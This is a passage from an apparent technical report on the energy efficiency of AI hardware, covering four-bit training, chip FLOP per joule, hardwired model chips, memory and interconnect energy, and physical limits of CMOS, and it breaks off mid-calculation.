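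*L* = *E* + *A* / (*e*<sub>N</sub>*N*)<sup>α</sup> + *B* / (*e*<sub>D</sub>*D*)<sup>β</sup>

where *E*, *A*, *B*, α and β are fitted constants. The factors *e*<sub>N</sub> and *e*<sub>D</sub> equal 1 at full precision and fall as rounding gets worse, so that the model behaves as if it had fewer parameters or less data. Agrusa and colleagues credit an earlier method called Quartet with linking errors in the forward pass to the first factor and bias in the backward pass to the second. In an earlier study of more than 465 training runs, *Scaling Laws for Precision* (2024), Kumar and colleagues estimated that the best precision for a fixed training budget was around seven or eight bits. Those models had at most 1.7 billion parameters and predate NVFP4, so the best precision may now be lower.

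In Nvidia's experiment with an 8-billion-parameter model, MXFP4 needed 36 per cent more tokens to close a gap of about one percentage point in loss and match NVFP4. If the extra tokens needed are proportional to the gap, closing a gap of 1.2 per cent would take roughly 45 per cent more tokens.

The time saved is about the same size. *Quartet II* (2026) reports that complete training steps ran 1.48 to 1.68 times as fast as in BF16, for models of 3.3 to 11 billion parameters on eight B200 chips. At a speed-up of 1.6, the extra tokens would reduce the net speed-up to a factor of about 1.1. *Dory1.0-4B* (2026), which describes a small model with about 4.5 trillion tokens of NVFP4 training, reports a speed-up of only about 20 per cent. Both figures are well below the fourfold increase in peak speed because attention, data transfer and the higher-precision layers don't get faster.

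A remedy that takes less compute is to switch to BF16 near the end of training, which Nvidia found reduces the gap. The *Dory1.0-4B* team did this for the last quarter of a schedule planned for 6 trillion tokens. If training runs 1.2 times as fast for three-quarters of the tokens, the whole run is about 1.14 times as fast. Developers who care only about test scores may leave the gap and keep the full speed-up. For forecasting, a gain of 1.1 to 1.7 times from four-bit training seems reasonable at present. Larger models will probably be towards the top of that range because they spend more of their time on multiplication.

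### How much of recent progress is fewer bits

The table below shows each chip's peak rate without sparsity, divided by its rated power. The 16-bit rates come from Epoch AI. The FP4 rates for Blackwell are the 16-bit rates multiplied by Nvidia's ratios of four and six.

| Chip | Released | Rated power | 16-bit, 10<sup>12</sup> FLOP/J | FP4, 10<sup>12</sup> FLOP/J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 2022 | 700 W | 1.4 | Not supported |
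| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) | 2024 | 1,000 W | 2.2 | 8.8 |
| AMD MI325X | 2024 | 1,000 W | 1.3 | Not supported |
| Nvidia Blackwell Ultra | 2025 | 1,400 W | 1.8 | 10.7 |
| Nvidia R200 (Rubin) | 2026 | 1,800–2,300 W | – | 11–28 |

Google's TPUs are missing because Google does not publish their rated power. Its Trillium chip from 2024 performs 9.2 × 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP/s in 16 bits, slightly less than an H100, and Google claims that the next generation, Ironwood, has twice Trillium's performance per watt. AMD's Helios racks, which are newer than the MI325X, are also missing because AMD (2026) advertises them as producing up to 30 per cent more tokens per dollar, a figure that can't be converted into energy use.

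Peak efficiency rose by a factor of 7.6 in about three years, from the H100 in 16 bits to Blackwell Ultra in FP4. The shorter format contributed a factor of 6, and everything else less than 1.3. Blackwell Ultra is less efficient than the B200 in 16-bit work. The B200's total gain is a factor of 6.2, with 4 from the format and about 1.6 from everything else.

Reducing precision can't keep producing gains like these. Between the V100 of 2017, which introduced fast 16-bit matrix units, and the B200 of 2024, two halvings of precision contributed gains of about 23 per cent a year. Only two more halvings are possible, from four bits to one. With the same shared scales as NVFP4, that reduction would cut storage from 4.5 bits per number to 1.5, a factor of 3 at most. A two-bit number has only four possible values, and training already fails at four bits unless some layers keep a longer format. The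 one-bit BitNet design shows that very short formats are possible, but mainly for models whose developers plan for them from the start.

The figure for Rubin has a wide range because sources disagree about what its peak rate means. Sharma (2026), in *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, argues that Rubin does not strictly improve on Blackwell in FLOP/J, because power per chip rose from about 1 kilowatt to between 1.8 and 2.3 kilowatts. His table gives 4 × 10<sup>13</sup> FLOP/J for the B200 in FP4 and 2.5 × 10<sup>13</sup> for the R200, both with sparsity. His B200 figure is ten times his 16-bit figure for the same chip, but Nvidia's paper gives a ratio of four. With that ratio and Epoch AI's 16-bit rate, the B200 reaches about 1.8 × 10<sup>13</sup> FLOP/J with sparsity.

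Rubin's 50 × 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s works out at 2.2 to 2.8 × 10<sup>13</sup> FLOP/J, about 1.2 to 1.6 times the B200's efficiency. Efficiency therefore rose, contrary to Sharma's claim, though on his reading of the specification the gain is small. Peak speed rose by a factor of 2.8, but higher power use cancelled much of that. On the long-run trend, efficiency would have doubled in those two years.

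This result depends on whether Rubin's rate of 50 × 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s is sparse, as Sharma labels it. Nvidia has described that rate as five times Blackwell's, a ratio that fits Blackwell's rate without sparsity. If Rubin can also sustain its rate without sparsity, it is 2.5 to 3.2 times as efficient as the B200 and ahead of the trend. Sharma also notes that Rubin's main efficiency advantage comes from faster memory and links at the rack level, which peak FLOP/J does not measure.

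### Logarithms instead of multiplication

Some companies change the arithmetic itself. Tensordyne, a start-up formerly called Recogni, stores numbers as logarithms, which turns multiplication into addition. To multiply 4 by 8, for example, the chip adds their base-two logarithms, 2 and 3, and gets 5, which stands for 32. Addition then becomes the difficult part. For two numbers with logarithms *x* and *y*, the logarithm of the sum is

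*x* + log<sub>2</sub>(1 + 2<sup>*y* − *x*</sup>)

and the chip has to look up or approximate the second term. A neural network needs an addition for nearly every multiplication, so the design works only if this approximation is both cheap and accurate.

Horowitz's estimates suggest an upper limit on the gain. An FP16 multiplication took 1.1 picojoules and an addition 0.4. Removing every multiplication from the 4 × 4 example would reduce the total from 126 picojoules to about 56, a factor of 2.3, before counting the extra energy that logarithmic addition needs. The limit is lower for FP4 because its two-digit multipliers are already tiny. Tensordyne could still gain from better accuracy at a given number of bits or from other parts of its system, but the logarithms alone would not explain a gain of more than about twofold.

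### Models fixed in silicon

Taalas, a Toronto start-up founded in 2023, goes furthest in specialisation. It builds a model's parameters into the transistors and wiring of a chip, which needs no high-bandwidth memory but can run only that model. Its first chip, HC1, contains Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model from Meta. In the company's announcement, *The path to ubiquitous AI*, Bajic claims that HC1 generates 17,000 tokens per second for each user, uses a tenth of the power of current systems and costs a twentieth as much to build.

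These figures come from Taalas. *Hardwired*, an analysis published three weeks after the launch, notes that no independent tests had appeared. The speed seems genuine, because there is a public demonstration and a contractor for the company confirms it in *Taalas HC1*. The contractor also says the 3-bit and 6-bit number formats clearly reduce the model's quality. Bajic acknowledges some loss and says the second generation, HC2, will use standard 4-bit numbers.

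The energy saving depends heavily on how many users the GPU is serving. *Hardwired* puts the HC1 card's power at about 200 watts, which gives 0.012 joules per token if 17,000 tokens per second is the card's total output. According to SiliconANGLE's *AMD acquires Taalas to hardwire AI models into silicon* (2026), Taalas claims 73 times the speed of Nvidia's H200. At that speed, an H200 serving one user would use up to 3 joules per token at its full 700 watts, or 250 times as much as the HC1. But the model needs only about 1.6 × 10<sup>10</sup> operations per token, so a B200 serving many users would match the HC1's energy per token by running at about 15 per cent of its FP4 peak. The HC1 is made on an older 6-nanometre process, and it would use less energy per token if it can serve several users at once. On present evidence, the HC1 has a very large advantage for instant replies, but it is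 uncertain whether it has one for bulk work.

Bajic argues that inference is important enough to justify a separate chip for each model. Only two of the chip's 100-plus layers change between models, and Taalas says it can turn a new model into hardware in two months. *Hardwired* adds that companies often use the same model for months or years after testing it and building products around it. The HC1 also lets customers make limited adjustments by fine-tuning small add-on sets of parameters.

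Critics doubt that hardware can keep up. Hardwareluxx's *Taalas HC1* points out that the 815-square-millimetre chip is already close to the largest size manufacturers can print, yet it holds only 8 billion parameters. A trillion-parameter model would need about 125 such chips, or 50 if each HC2 holds the 20 billion parameters that SiliconANGLE reports as its target. The owner would have to replace all of them to change the model. Many large models also use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, so much of the silicon would be idle.

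A fixed chip also cannot benefit from better algorithms. If the operations needed for a given quality halved every nine months, as Pilz and colleagues found for image classifiers, a GPU running newer models would cancel a tenfold advantage in about 30 months and a twofold advantage in nine, two of which Taalas would have spent making the chip. Hard-wiring therefore makes the most sense for small, heavily used models that need fast replies, such as those for speech or simple coding assistance. It is no use for training, where the parameters change constantly.

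The chip manufacturer AMD completed its purchase of Taalas on 17 November 2026 for about $2.9 billion, of which up to $1.4 billion depends on certain conditions (박, 2026). AMD plans to combine Taalas's technology with its Instinct GPUs, which would let customers keep flexible hardware for new models and use fixed chips for settled ones (AMD, 2026). It has not said which products will use the technology or when they will go on sale (*AMD купила разработчика ИИ-чипов Taalas*, 2026).

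## Gains in memory and in links between chips

Taalas's chip never reads parameters from separate memory because they are part of its wiring. A chip that has to run many models does need to read them from memory, but its designers can reduce the energy each read uses by moving the data a shorter distance. This saves the most energy when the chip serves few users at once or handles long conversations, and very little when it processes many short conversations at once.

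### Why moving data uses energy

Each time a circuit charges or discharges a wire to change a bit, it uses an energy of

*E* = ½*CV*<sup>2</sup>

where *V* is the voltage and *C* is the capacitance, the amount of charge the wire takes up per volt. Voltage counts twice because a higher voltage puts more charge on the wire and also gives each unit of charge more energy. Capacitance grows in proportion to length. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023) puts it at about 2 picofarads per centimetre on present chips. At 0.7 volts, a one-centimetre wire therefore uses ½ × 2 × 0.7<sup>2</sup> ≈ 0.5 picojoules per change, and a one-millimetre wire a tenth of that.

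Chip voltages are no longer falling much, and better insulating materials are unlikely to reduce a wire's capacitance per centimetre by more than a factor of about four, so the main way left to save energy is to shorten the wires. *Attojoule Optoelectronics for Low-Energy Information Processing and Communications* (2016) cites an estimate that charging a wire only three transistor widths long takes as much energy as switching the transistor.

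Copper links between chips weaken and distort fast signals, and the effect grows with distance. The circuits at each end use additional power to correct for this.

The table below combines measurements and estimates. *TokenJoule* (2026), a method for modelling the energy use of language models, lists values from tests on Nvidia's A100, a GPU from 2020. *LLMET* (2026) gives values for SRAM, the fast memory on the processor itself. The HBM value comes from *Understanding the Power Consumption of Modern High Bandwidth Memory* (2026), for which Olgun, Galanopoulos and colleagues ran a test program on three H200 GPUs. The memory drew 248 watts while delivering 4.52 terabytes per second, which works out to 6.9 picojoules per bit. The link figures come from Kohli and Teissier's *VCSEL-based CPO for Scale-Up in A.I. Datacenter* (2026) and include the circuits at both ends. *Dark Memory and Accelerator-Rich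 System Optimization in the Dark Silicon Era* (2016) supplies two older values for comparison.

| Path | Picojoules per bit | Source |
|---|---|---|
| On-chip SRAM, 40 megabytes, 7 nm | 0.5 | *LLMET* |
| On-chip SRAM, 128 megabytes, 3 nm | 0.9 | *LLMET* |
| On-chip SRAM, 1 gigabyte, 3 nm | 2.4 | *LLMET* |
| A100's 40-megabyte on-chip cache | 4.7 | *TokenJoule* |
| A100's HBM | 13.1 | *TokenJoule* |
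| H200's HBM3E | 6.9 | Olgun and colleagues |
| Copper cable, up to about 1 metre | 5 | Kohli and Teissier |
| Optical link packaged with the chip | about 8 | Kohli and Teissier |
| Pluggable optical module | 10–13.5 | Kohli and Teissier |
| **Older:** small SRAM, 45 nm | 0.7 | *Dark Memory* |
| **Older:** DRAM, 45 nm era | 40 | *Dark Memory* |

The two figures for 40 megabytes of on-chip memory differ almost tenfold. The higher one probably includes moving the data across the GPU to the arithmetic units, while the lower one covers the memory block alone.

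*AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) still uses older energy figures. It compares 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules for fetching 64 bits from off-chip memory with a few picojoules for an operation, and describes the gap as roughly three orders of magnitude. The memory figure is equivalent to 20 to 41 picojoules per bit, three to six times what the H200 needs. With the H200's memory and the A100's arithmetic, fetching an 8-bit parameter takes about 55 picojoules and the multiply-add that uses it takes about 1.4, so the ratio is about 40.

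### Arithmetic intensity

How much memory matters depends on how often the chip uses each piece of data it fetches. Arithmetic intensity measures this as the number of operations per byte read from memory. A chip's break-even intensity is its peak rate of operations divided by its memory bandwidth, the rate at which memory delivers data. *Broadcast, Don't Replicate* (2026) gives 1.979 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second in 8 bits and 3.35 × 10<sup>12</sup> bytes per second for an accelerator of the H100's class:

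1.979 × 10<sup>15</sup> ÷ 3.35 × 10<sup>12</sup> ≈ 590 operations per byte

Below this intensity the arithmetic units wait for memory, and above it memory waits for them.

A language model can process all the tokens of a prompt together, but it writes its answer one token at a time because each token depends on the ones before it. With 8-bit parameters, the chip reads one byte per parameter and performs two operations with it for each token. A prompt of 1,000 tokens therefore gives 2,000 operations per byte, and arithmetic limits the speed. When the model writes, the chip has to read all the parameters again for every token. For one user, that gives only two operations per byte, and the chip can reach at most 0.34 per cent of its peak arithmetic speed. An H100 takes 21 milliseconds to read 70 gigabytes, so a model of that size can't write more than about 48 tokens per second for a single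 user, however fast the arithmetic is.

Arithmetic intensity rises in proportion to the number of users in a batch, so on these figures the arithmetic units would be fully busy with about 295 users.

In *RPU*, Adiletta, Wei and Brooks (2026) measured power and memory use on four H100s running a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with a batch of 32 requests. The GPUs drew 90 per cent of their rated power while reading the prompts, but 34 per cent while writing the responses. While writing, they used 32 per cent of their memory bandwidth, because starting many small tasks and passing results between GPUs took up time, and faster memory alone would not have removed those delays.

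### The energy needed to write one token

The same 70-billion-parameter model shows how the energy divides between memory and arithmetic:

1. In 8 bits, the parameters take up 70 × 10<sup>9</sup> × 8 = 5.6 × 10<sup>11</sup> bits.
2. At a round 5 picojoules per bit, reading them once takes 2.8 joules.
3. One token needs 2 × 70 × 10<sup>9</sup> = 1.4 × 10<sup>11</sup> operations. At the 0.70 picojoules that *TokenJoule* gives for an FP16 operation on the A100, this takes about 0.1 joules.

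For a batch of *N* users, the energy per token is therefore about 2.8/*N* + 0.1 joules. A single user needs 2.9 joules per token, nearly all of it for memory. With a batch of 28, the two terms are equal and the total is 0.2 joules.

The energy break-even of 28 is far below the speed break-even of 295. Between the two, arithmetic uses more energy than reading the parameters, but the arithmetic units still spend much of their time waiting for data. Faster memory would speed up answers in this range but save little energy per token beyond what the chip uses while waiting.

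The break-even also depends on the hardware. At the 6.9 picojoules per bit measured on the H200, reading the parameters takes 3.8 joules. An H100 running at its 8-bit peak and rated power uses 0.35 picojoules per operation, half the A100 figure. Together, these values move the energy break-even to a batch of nearly 80.

The example's largest omission is the stored context of each conversation. The model keeps intermediate results, called keys and values, for every token so far to avoid recomputing them. It has to read this whole store, the KV cache, to generate each new token. Patel and Singh calculate that for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model at 16-bit precision, the cache takes up 1.3 gigabytes after about 4,000 tokens and 42.9 gigabytes after 128,000. At 5 picojoules per bit, reading it adds 0.05 joules per token in the shorter conversation and 1.7 joules in the longer one.

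Batching doesn't reduce the energy needed to read the stored keys and values, because each user has a separate conversation. Storing them also limits the batch size, since 32 conversations of 128,000 tokens would need about 1.4 terabytes of memory. Newer models can store less. The method DeepSeek introduced compresses the keys and values to about a tenth of what the original transformer design needed.

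The example also leaves out idle power and the energy used to move data within and between chips. *From Tokens to Watt-hours* (2026) allows for wasted memory traffic by multiplying the energy by a factor of at least one, and counts writing to the stored context as well as reading from it. Another correction is needed for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. These models read fewer parameters for a single user, but users in the same batch often need different experts, so they share fewer of the reads.

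### Newer generations of HBM

HBM is a stack of DRAM chips with vertical wires running through it. DRAM stores each bit as charge on a tiny capacitor. Ma and Patterson (2026) report in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* that a stack of HBM3, from 2022, delivers 819 gigabytes per second, and a stack of HBM4, introduced in 2026, delivers 2,048.

Energy per bit has hardly improved with HBM4, the latest generation of high-bandwidth memory, according to Olgun and colleagues. They built a power model from measurements of 36 older HBM2 chips and found it accurate to within about 5 per cent for the H200's memory. Using this model, they estimated that HBM4 needs 3.7 to 9.5 per cent less energy per bit than HBM3E at the same speed per wire, and between zero and 6 per cent less when both run at full speed. The model uses electrical currents from the older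 generation, so improvements in manufacturing could make real chips somewhat more efficient.

Newer HBM therefore makes answers faster, but a memory system that delivers twice the data draws nearly twice the power. HBM is also expensive. Ma and Patterson report that its price per gigabyte rose by 35 per cent from 2023 to 2025, even though ordinary memory had become much cheaper before the recent shortage.

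Published figures for HBM's absolute energy use differ. Ma and Patterson give a rough 40 watts for an HBM4 stack delivering 1,638 gigabytes per second, or 3.1 picojoules per bit, and Adiletta and colleagues quote 3.44 picojoules per bit for HBM3E. Both are about half the figure measured on the H200, but that figure includes idle power. The choice of HBM figure alone can double the apparent gain from a new memory, so forecasters need to know which one a comparison uses.

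One proposal is to make HBM modules smaller. Wires inside the stack use about 74 per cent of HBM's energy when it streams data, and much of their length serves only to reach extra capacity. Adiletta and colleagues designed a module that holds 0.77 gigabytes instead of 48. By their modelling, it would use 1.45 picojoules per bit, 2.4 times less than HBM3E, but cost 1.81 times as much per gigabyte. A 70-gigabyte AI model would need about 91 modules, which together would deliver 23 terabytes per second. In simulation, a system using these modules responds up to 45 times faster than H100s with the same total power. But nobody has made the memory, and the comparison is for small batches, where GPUs perform worst.

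### Memory stacked on the processor

HBM sits beside the accelerator, so data travels down the stack and then sideways. Bonding the memory directly on top of the processor removes most of that distance. *A Full-Stack Performance Evaluation Infrastructure for 3D-DRAM-based LLM Accelerators* (2026) describes joining the two chips with copper pillars 3 micrometres apart, about 110,000 per square millimetre. The paper gives an energy use of 0.66 to 0.88 picojoules per bit, 77 to 83 per cent below HBM. Those percentages imply about 3.9 picojoules per bit for HBM, so the saving would be larger against the H200 measurement, which is higher.

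The table applies these figures to the 70-billion-parameter model, using 0.77 picojoules for stacked memory. The last column is for the case where all 32 users have conversations of 128,000 tokens, and it excludes the extra arithmetic these conversations need.

| Memory | One user, short conversation | 32 users, short conversations | 32 users, long conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM, 5 pJ per bit | 2.9 J | 0.19 J | 1.9 J |
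| Small-capacity HBM, 1.45 pJ | 0.9 J | 0.12 J | 0.6 J |
| Stacked DRAM, 0.77 pJ | 0.5 J | 0.11 J | 0.4 J |

Stacked memory cuts energy use by a factor of about five for a single user or for long conversations, but by a factor of only about 1.7 for the batch of short conversations. All of these gains would be smaller for the whole data centre, according to the partial-gain formula given earlier.

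Heat is the main difficulty with stacking memory and a processor together. A stack has less surface to cool than two chips side by side, and DRAM works poorly when hot. Ma and Patterson suggest running the processor slowly, which is acceptable for writing answers because memory already limits the speed of that step. A slower processor would make the chip worse at training and at reading prompts. They also describe a less radical version that puts the processor in the bottom layer of an existing HBM stack, which keeps the bandwidth and uses a half to a third of the power.

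A longer-term idea is to build layers of memory directly on a finished processor during manufacturing. *LLMET* estimates that a gigabyte of such memory at 3 nanometres would use 0.77 picojoules per bit, compared with 2.4 for a gigabyte of flat SRAM, whose wires cross a much larger area. *AI+HW 2035* (Chen, Cong and colleagues, 2026) treats dense stacking of memory and processors as part of a ten-year programme, so a forecast for the next two or three years should probably not count on it for large data-centre chips.

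EUCLYD claims a memory bandwidth of 8,000 terabytes per second for each of the 32 packages in its planned rack, or about 2 × 10<sup>18</sup> bits per second in total. Even if memory used the rack's entire 125 kilowatts, it would have only 0.06 picojoules for each bit, about a tenth of the figure for stacked DRAM. By the wire formula, that is enough to send a bit along little more than a millimetre of wire. The rack must therefore either run its memory far below the advertised rate or fetch most of its data from circuits right next to those that do the arithmetic.

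### Processing near memory

Designers can also bring simple digital processors to the memory. Ma and Patterson distinguish processing in memory, where the processors are on the memory chip itself, from processing near memory, where they are on a separate chip close by. They estimate that processors on the memory chip get 5 to 10 times the usual bandwidth per watt and processors nearby 2 to 5 times. (Analog computing in memory, which calculates with electrical currents, is an alternative substrate.)

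They still prefer a separate processing chip near the memory for data centres. Processors on a memory chip can each reach only 32 to 64 megabytes, so software would have to split a 70-gigabyte model into more than a thousand pieces that rarely need to exchange data. With a separate chip, the pieces can be 16 to 32 gigabytes. Processors made with DRAM manufacturing processes are also slower and less efficient, and they take up space that could hold data. Samsung and SK Hynix have made memory chips with built-in processors, and the chip company Marvell has a product that does the processing near the memory, but GPUs with HBM remain the standard for large models.

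Reading memory takes energy even when the processor is moved closer to it. In *Sangam* (2025), a design for processing in DRAM, activating and reading the memory still accounts for roughly 80 to 95 per cent of the energy.

### High-bandwidth flash

Flash memory, the kind used in phones and solid-state drives, holds far more data than DRAM in the same space. The manufacturer SanDisk proposed stacking it like HBM, and SK Hynix later joined the development. Ma and Patterson compare rough figures for one stack of each:

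| | High-bandwidth flash | HBM4 |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 512 GB | 48 GB |
| Read bandwidth | 1,638 GB/s | 1,638 GB/s |
| Power | under 80 W | 40 W |
| Time to begin a read | microseconds | 10–100 nanoseconds |
| Tolerance for rewriting | low | high |

Flash saves energy by letting fewer accelerators hold a model, although it may need up to twice as much energy as HBM to read each bit. A trillion 8-bit parameters would fit in two flash stacks, compared with 21 stacks of HBM4. But reading all of them from two stacks would take 0.3 seconds, which is too slow for most uses if every token needs every parameter. Flash therefore suits very large mixture-of-experts models that read a small part of their parameters at a time.

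Rewriting wears flash out. Flash can hold fixed parameters or a document collection that rarely changes, but it can't hold the stored context, which grows with every token, and it is unsuitable for training, where every step changes the parameters. A system would therefore still need some HBM. Researchers are working out how to combine the two in designs such as *FLINT* (2026), but high-bandwidth flash has not yet been proven in large-scale use.

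### Wafer-scale chips

Manufacturers make chips by printing many copies on a disc of silicon, called a wafer, and cutting them apart. Cerebras, an American company, keeps the wafer whole and uses it as one large chip. *DABench-LLM* (Hu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's previous-generation chip, the WSE-2, which has 850,000 small processors, each with 48 kilobytes of SRAM beside it. This memory totals 40 gigabytes and has a bandwidth of 20 petabytes per second, about 6,000 times that of an H100. At that rate, the processors could read all of it in two millionths of a second. The links between processors also stay on the silicon, which avoids most of the cables and switches that a cluster of GPUs needs.

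The main weakness of these wafers is their limited memory capacity. Adiletta and colleagues note that a 70-billion-parameter model needs four Cerebras wafers, and a trillion-parameter model with 8-bit parameters would need 25 WSE-2 wafers, which hold 40 gigabytes each. SRAM uses six transistors per bit, and *More than MACs* (2025) points out that its area has hardly shrunk with recent manufacturing processes, so newer wafers will not hold much more. Ma and Patterson write that Cerebras and Groq, another company that relied on SRAM, both had to add external DRAM later. Reading data from that DRAM loses the energy advantage of SRAM.

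Wafer-scale chips are already on sale, unlike most of the other options here. They work best for customers who want very fast answers from a model that fits on a few wafers. The on-wafer links should help with training, and Hu and colleagues used the WSE-2 to train models from the GPT-2 and Llama 2 families. Those models are far smaller than frontier models, so the results are weak evidence of whether wafers would save energy in a frontier training run.

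### Optical links beside the chip

A light signal in a glass fibre loses almost no power over the length of a data centre. Most optical links today convert electrical signals to light in pluggable modules at the edge of a circuit board, so the signal first crosses the board in copper. That crossing takes about 3.5 picojoules per bit. Co-packaged optics puts the converter in the same package as the switch or accelerator and removes most of that copper.

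Kohli and Teissier give 13.5 picojoules per bit for an ordinary pluggable link and about 8 for the co-packaged designs of Nvidia and Broadcom. Bernadskiy, Carson and colleagues, who work for the optical-link seller Lightmatter, give higher figures in *Accelerating Frontier MoE Training with 3D Integrated Optics* (2025), with 21 for pluggable links and 12 for co-packaged ones. In both sources, co-packaging saves about 40 per cent of the energy per bit.

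Copper still uses less energy than optics over the distances it can cover, at about 5 picojoules per bit. At current speeds it works only up to about a metre, which confines the fastest links to one or two racks. Nvidia's NVL72 rack connects its 72 GPUs with more than 5,000 copper cables. According to Nvidia, using pluggable optics for these links would have added 20 kilowatts to a 120-kilowatt rack.

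Future optical links may use less energy than copper. Lightmatter's stacked design needs about 4.3 picojoules per bit by the company's figures, and Kohli and Teissier estimate 0.75 for arrays of many slow lasers. The direct saving would be modest. A GPU that sends 14.4 terabits per second at 5 picojoules per bit uses 72 watts for its links, so eliminating that use entirely would save only about 7 per cent of a 1,000-watt chip's power.

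Nvidia and Broadcom have adopted co-packaged optics for the networks that join racks together. Lasers tend to fail more often than copper connections, and a part inside a package is harder to replace than one that plugs in. But in early tests, Meta and Broadcom ran co-packaged optical links for more than a million device-hours in harsh conditions without an interruption.

### What better links do for model size

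Optical links mainly help by letting more accelerators work as one machine. When a model is too large for one chip, developers split it across several, which exchange results many times for every token. Ma and Patterson explain that delay matters more than bandwidth in inference because these messages are small. Bandwidth matters more in training, where the messages are large.

Memory capacity limits the size of the model that fits in a group of chips joined by fast links. With 180 gigabytes per GPU, a rack of 72 GPUs holds 13 terabytes, enough for up to 13 trillion 8-bit parameters if no room is left for stored context. Training commonly needs around 16 bytes per parameter, because the chips also store gradients and their running averages, so the same rack can train a model of about 0.8 trillion parameters. A group of 512 GPUs could hold about 5.8 trillion during training. Developers already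 train across many racks, but utilisation falls if too much of the traffic goes over the slower links between them.

Slow links between chips delay mixture-of-experts models most, because each token may need experts on several chips. Bernadskiy and colleagues cite a finding that this traffic can take 47 per cent of the time for a forward pass even over fast links. They calculate that their optics would make training 2.7 times faster for models of more than a trillion parameters. If the whole speedup came from faster communication, communication would have to take up at least 63 per cent of the original training time. The 2.7 figure therefore probably applies to models whose experts are spread across racks joined by slow links, and a model that fits within one rack would gain much less.

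More energy-efficient memory access helps training less than inference, because training chips use each parameter for thousands of tokens per read, although they still have to move a large amount of intermediate data. Better links between chips affect forecasts of training compute mainly by increasing utilisation and the size of model that developers can train efficiently. Stacked memory and processing near memory mostly affect forecasts of inference, where the gain depends on how many users share each read and how long their conversations are.

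## How much room conventional silicon has left

Better memory and links reduce the energy that chips use to move data. The transistors and wires that do the arithmetic can also become more efficient, up to a physical limit. The most detailed estimate puts that limit at about 200 times the efficiency of Nvidia's H100, with wide uncertainty. The better transistors in chip manufacturers' plans up to 2038 would provide only a small part of that improvement.

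### Why progress slowed

Koomey's law is the observation that the number of operations per joule doubles at a regular interval. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* gives the interval as about 1.5 years between 1946 and 2000 and about 2.7 years since then, which means annual growth fell from about 59 per cent to about 29 per cent.

Much of the slowdown came from the end of Dennard scaling. In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM showed how manufacturers could shrink a transistor's dimensions and voltage together. If both halve, the capacitance halves and the square of the voltage falls to a quarter, so each switching operation uses an eighth of the energy. Four times as many transistors fit in the same area and run twice as fast while producing the same total heat.

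This worked as long as the voltage kept falling. *The Incredible Shrinking Transistor* describes a drop from 5 volts to 1.2 by about 2005, which alone reduced the energy per switch by a factor of 17. The drop from 1.2 volts to roughly 0.7 today has reduced it by only another factor of 3.

The obstacle is leakage, because a transistor never switches off completely. At room temperature, the leakage current rises about tenfold for every 60 millivolts that designers lower the threshold, the voltage at which the transistor turns on. They therefore have to keep the threshold high, and the circuit becomes very slow if the supply voltage falls too close to it. Manufacturers still fit more transistors on each chip, but the energy each one uses no longer falls enough to match, so chips draw more power. *TSMC's Push for Energy-Efficient AI* (Nenni, 2025) reports that AI accelerators now use three times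 as much power per package as they did five years earlier.

### Landauer's bound

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing information must release heat. The minimum for each erased bit is

*E* = *kT* ln 2

where *k* is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10<sup>−23</sup> joules per kelvin) and *T* is the temperature. At 300 kelvins, about room temperature, this is 2.9 × 10<sup>−21</sup> joules. One joule could therefore erase about 3.5 × 10<sup>20</sup> bits, a figure that Takahashi and Hayashi (2026), in *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, describe as far above what hardware achieves. It can't be read as FLOP/J, because one floating-point operation involves many bits.

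*A Path Toward Ultra-Low-Energy Computing*, by DeBenedictis, Frank and colleagues, explains that the bound applies only to lost information, though people often treat it as a minimum for every operation. An AND gate, for example, outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1, so an output of 0 could have come from any of three input pairs. If all four pairs are equally likely and the gate discards its inputs, 2 bits go in and 0.81 bits come out. Losing 1.19 bits releases at least 3.4 × 10<sup>−21</sup> joules. Reversible logic, an alternative substrate, is designed to avoid this release of energy by losing no information.

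A switch that used only Landauer's minimum energy would be useless, because random thermal motion would keep flipping it. In a simple model, the chance of a flip is *e*<sup>−*E*/*kT*</sup>, where *E* is the energy barrier between the switch's two states. With a barrier equal to Landauer's minimum, *kT* ln 2, the chance is one half. The H100 has 80 billion transistors and runs at 1.83 billion cycles per second. If each transistor had one chance to fail per cycle, limiting the whole chip to one error a year would take a barrier of about 64 *kT*, or 2.6 × 10<sup>−19</sup> joules, which is roughly 90 times Landauer's minimum.

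If a tenth of the H100's transistors switch in each cycle, its 700-watt power draw works out to about 4.8 × 10<sup>−17</sup> joules per switch, including the energy used in the wires. This is about 17,000 times the Landauer bound, so the bound is of little use for predicting when progress will stop. A useful limit has to account for reliability, wiring and the number of switches in an operation.

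### Estimating the limit for CMOS

Anson Ho, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu made such an estimate in 2023, in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*. They add the energy of the transistors to the energy of the wires between them:

*E* = *Q*<sub>S</sub> × *N*<sub>T</sub> + *C*<sub>L</sub> × *L* × *N* × *V*<sup>2</sup>

The second term is the wire formula from the previous section without the factor of one half, because the term includes both charging and discharging. The inputs describe the best four-bit hardware that CMOS might ever allow.

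| Input | Range | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| *Q*<sub>S</sub>, energy per switch | 3 × 10<sup>−20</sup> to 10<sup>−18</sup> J | Landauer's bound plus a margin for reliability |
| *N*<sub>T</sub>, switches per operation | 30 to 3,000 | A four-bit multiplier, without and with overhead |
| *C*<sub>L</sub>, wire capacitance | 0.2 to 2 picofarads per cm | A tenfold improvement, or today's value |
| *L*, average wire length | 12.5 to 190 nm | Five times the spacing of future transistors |
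| *N*, wires charged per operation | 30 to 3,000 | One wire per switch |
| *V*, supply voltage | 0.1 to 0.6 V | An optimistic minimum, or an industry projection |

The estimate of how many transistors switch starts from a published multiplier design that needs about 300 transistors. Typically about a tenth of a circuit's transistors switch in each cycle, which gives about 30. The upper figure assumes ten times as many transistors, to allow for control and other overhead, and that nearly all of them switch.

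For transistors alone, these inputs give a limit of between 3.3 × 10<sup>14</sup> and 1.1 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP/J. For wires alone, the worst and best cases are:

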